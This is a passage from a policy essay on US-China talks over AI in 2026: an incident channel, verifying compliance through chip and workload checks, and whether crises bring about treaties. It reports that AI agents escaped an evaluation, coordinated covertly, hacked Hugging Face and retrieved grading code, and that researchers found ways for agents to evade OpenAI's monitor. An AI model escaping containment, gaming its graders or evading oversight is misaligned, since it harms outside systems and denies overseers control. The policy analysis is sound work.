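The main AI outcome of the Shenzhen meeting was a promise about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention this promise, but reports that Xi called more generally for coordination against AI's safety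 risks and for keeping AI under human control. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the promise would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but no official list of those guardrails seems to exist. None of this would give Pelham new duties.

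### Why a channel is easier than a standard

A shared standard would require the United States and China to decide in advance how much danger is acceptable and then enforce that limit on their own companies. A communication channel requires neither, because each government chooses what to report, keeps its power over its own providers, and can stop responding at any time.

Both countries would also benefit from using it. Suppose some of Pelham's agents escape from a test and break into a hospital's network in Shanghai. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might have only hours to guess whether an American spy agency was behind it. A quick message explaining the accident and how to recognise the agents' traffic would help the hospital and might prevent retaliation. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)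 reports that Bessent said one of the dialogue's aims was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar deal in 1971, before they had agreed on any limit to the number of their missiles. They promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon.

But a channel between the two governments is useful only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency, which seems right given the declined call.

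Neither government has defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they haven't said who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists questions to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would make the channel much more like a treaty.

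A government can also share only what it knows. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is reasonable for a regulator preparing a case but too slow to help a hospital whose computers have stopped working. The channel will therefore depend partly on faster domestic reporting rules.

### How far each side has moved

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

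Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that Trump opposed "globalist" rather than "robust" regulation. "Robust" would mean he was rejecting strict rules at home too, while "globalist" would limit his objection to rules from abroad. The second reading would fit better with his administration's restrictions on Anthropic in June. It would also match what Kratsios wrote after the September summit, which Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*: dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Either way, Trump was ruling out an international body with power over American companies.

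Bessent has been more open to cooperation. He expects the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, thinks the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. An exchange of practices is far short of a common duty, but it at least concerns the decision Pelham has to make.

The most striking sign of a shift in China's position is a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

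The essay is decent evidence that China's leadership takes loss of control seriously. Part of the motive may be that China is behind in computing power and wants the leading country to slow down, but that doesn't explain why a party journal would publish a warning to Chinese officials, who might then restrain Chinese companies too. The essay is weak evidence that China would let foreigners check its laboratories. At the Security Council, China emphasised each country's freedom to choose its own technology, and WAICO has no inspectors.

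China has also stopped arms control talks over unrelated disputes. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A similar dispute could easily end AI talks too.

Disputes over chips make a deal harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes. A freeze on computing power at present levels would lock in the American lead, so China would probably refuse it. Trump would probably refuse an equal limit on the size of each training run because it would restrict American companies first.

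### What inspectors would have to check

Neither government would rely on the other's word that it was following an important rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, is the most detailed public plan for checking compliance. It describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that some of the equipment still has to be built and tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

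A full system would involve roughly these steps.

Each country declares its large data centres, and the others check the list against satellite images, power records and chip sales. This works better for larger training runs. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or roughly 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days. To reach 10²⁶ operations in that time, a company would need about 32,000 H100s and perhaps 45 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. To reach 10²⁵, it would need about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which would fit inside an ordinary data centre. Declarations are becoming less reliable because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10²⁶ operations and newer chips need less space and power.

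**Checking chips.** Inspectors visit a declared site and compare a random sample of chip serial numbers with the list. If someone has secretly removed 2% of the chips, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Chips could also help show their location. If a chip answers a coded message from a nearby server within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometres from the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

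In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in chips sold to China, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features. China might react similarly to the optional location software Nvidia announced later that year. It is unlikely to trust a device that only Americans designed, and the United States would also be unlikely to trust one from Huawei.

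**Checking workloads.** The inspectors also need to know what the chips have been used for. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which a provider saves copies of a model during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. The inspectors later choose a stretch of training at random and have the provider repeat it. If the fingerprints match, the provider's record is probably accurate. The method is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates huge numbers of attempts at a task and much of that work looks like answering customers.

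**Testing models.** Inspectors can also use a fingerprint to prove that the model Pelham released is the one they tested. They can't use it to prove that the tests were any good, especially if the model recognised them. Skilled outsiders can still find a lot. In 2026, two researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. But OpenAI had invited them, and it would be much less willing to give Chinese officials the same access.

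**Protecting secrets.** Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since they have to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. British and Norwegian researchers built a device for this, called an information barrier, which takes detailed measurements but shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host worries that the device could be used to spy, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. One solution is to build several copies and let the inspector choose one at random to use and another to take apart. A data centre would need a more complicated version.

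| Check | What is ready | What isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Satellite images and power records for large sites | A reliable way to find small or scattered ones |
| Chips | Serial numbers, sales records and some location software | Shared records for Chinese-made chips; a device both sides trust |
| Workloads | Methods that researchers have tried on a small scale | Equipment that can withstand a government trying to fool it |
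| Models | Joint tests among allied institutes | Joint tests with China; tests that models can't recognise |
| Secrets | Experience from nuclear research | Proven equipment for AI data centres |

Governments could therefore verify compliance with a rule about very large training runs fairly soon, at least roughly, but they couldn't yet confirm that nobody had trained a dangerous model on a few thousand chips.

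Checking content rules requires testing a chatbot's answers rather than inspecting hardware. A censored model and an uncensored one can run on the same chips and use the same power, so a data centre inspection cannot show which one is running. Anyone in Shanghai or Chicago can ask a chatbot about a banned subject and write down the answer, but testers would have to do this thousands of times, in several languages and from ordinary accounts, since a provider might treat known testers differently. A government that wanted to check what chatbots told real users would have to read users' conversations, which would be worse than most of the problems it was trying to solve. One advantage of separating the two kinds of check is that China could admit inspectors to its data centres without giving them any say over its censorship.

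### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue in their Chatham House paper that rapid progress towards global rules "may only become politically feasible in the event of a crisis". The Chernobyl disaster supports their argument. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Soviet officials said nothing publicly until Swedish workers had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

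But the negotiators could build on guidelines the IAEA had published on the same subject the year before, and they were asking governments only to share information. Although Covid-19 killed millions of people, countries took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement. By the time they adopted it in May 2025, the United States had left the talks, and governments had put off the difficult rules on sharing viruses and vaccines.

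A crisis can also push governments apart. If a Chinese model helped someone attack an American city, Congress would probably want sanctions more than a treaty. Chatham House seems right that a disaster would make officials more willing to act, but what they did would depend heavily on who they blamed and whether anyone had a draft agreement ready. Waiting for a disaster would still be a terrible strategy, since the first serious one caused by AI might be an epidemic.

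### The Hugging Face break-in

Governments had a smaller test in the summer of 2026. In July, some of OpenAI's agents got out of an evaluation of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

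OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Bessent blamed the company's management, saying laboratories were responsible for their own actions and could slow down at any time. The Security Council discussed AI safety in September, the European Commission questioned OpenAI, and California sued the company in November.

The two governments' agreement on an incident channel also came about ten weeks after the attack. In May, two months before the attack, Trump and Xi had already agreed to hold a dialogue, so the attack doesn't explain the whole agreement, but it may well have persuaded them to add the channel.

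No government responded to the incident with a binding international rule. METR, a private group, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, but no international team did. The US government didn't require a licence for similar evaluations, and the United States and China didn't publish a common definition of an incident, although they had a recent example to discuss.

Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek distribute their models through Hugging Face, so people in China would have had good reason to want a warning if the agents had tampered with the model files. American officials might still say that the attack was none of China's business, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States.

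Chatham House could fairly reply that nobody died in the break-in, so this wasn't the sort of crisis it meant. The break-in is better evidence of what a moderate scare can do. It led governments to talk to each other and investigate a company, but not to give up any authority.

### Signs that consent is growing

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Friendly statements about human control wouldn't mean much, since both governments already make them. The following steps would be better evidence, beginning with the easiest:

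1. The two governments publish a definition of an incident, name the offices that will answer the channel, and hold a drill.
2. One of them uses the channel to admit an embarrassing accident that the other hadn't discovered.
3. American and Chinese institutes run the same dangerous-capability test on the same downloadable model and compare results.
4. Each country declares its largest civilian AI data centres and lets the other, or a neutral team, count the chips at one of them.
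5. Both pass laws requiring their providers to cooperate with such checks, so that a change of mood in Washington or Beijing can't end them overnight.
6. One of them holds back a model from its own leading company because outside testers found it too dangerous.

The first two could happen within months and would cost little. The sixth would be the first real case of either country accepting an outside authority over AI, even if its own government still issued the final order.
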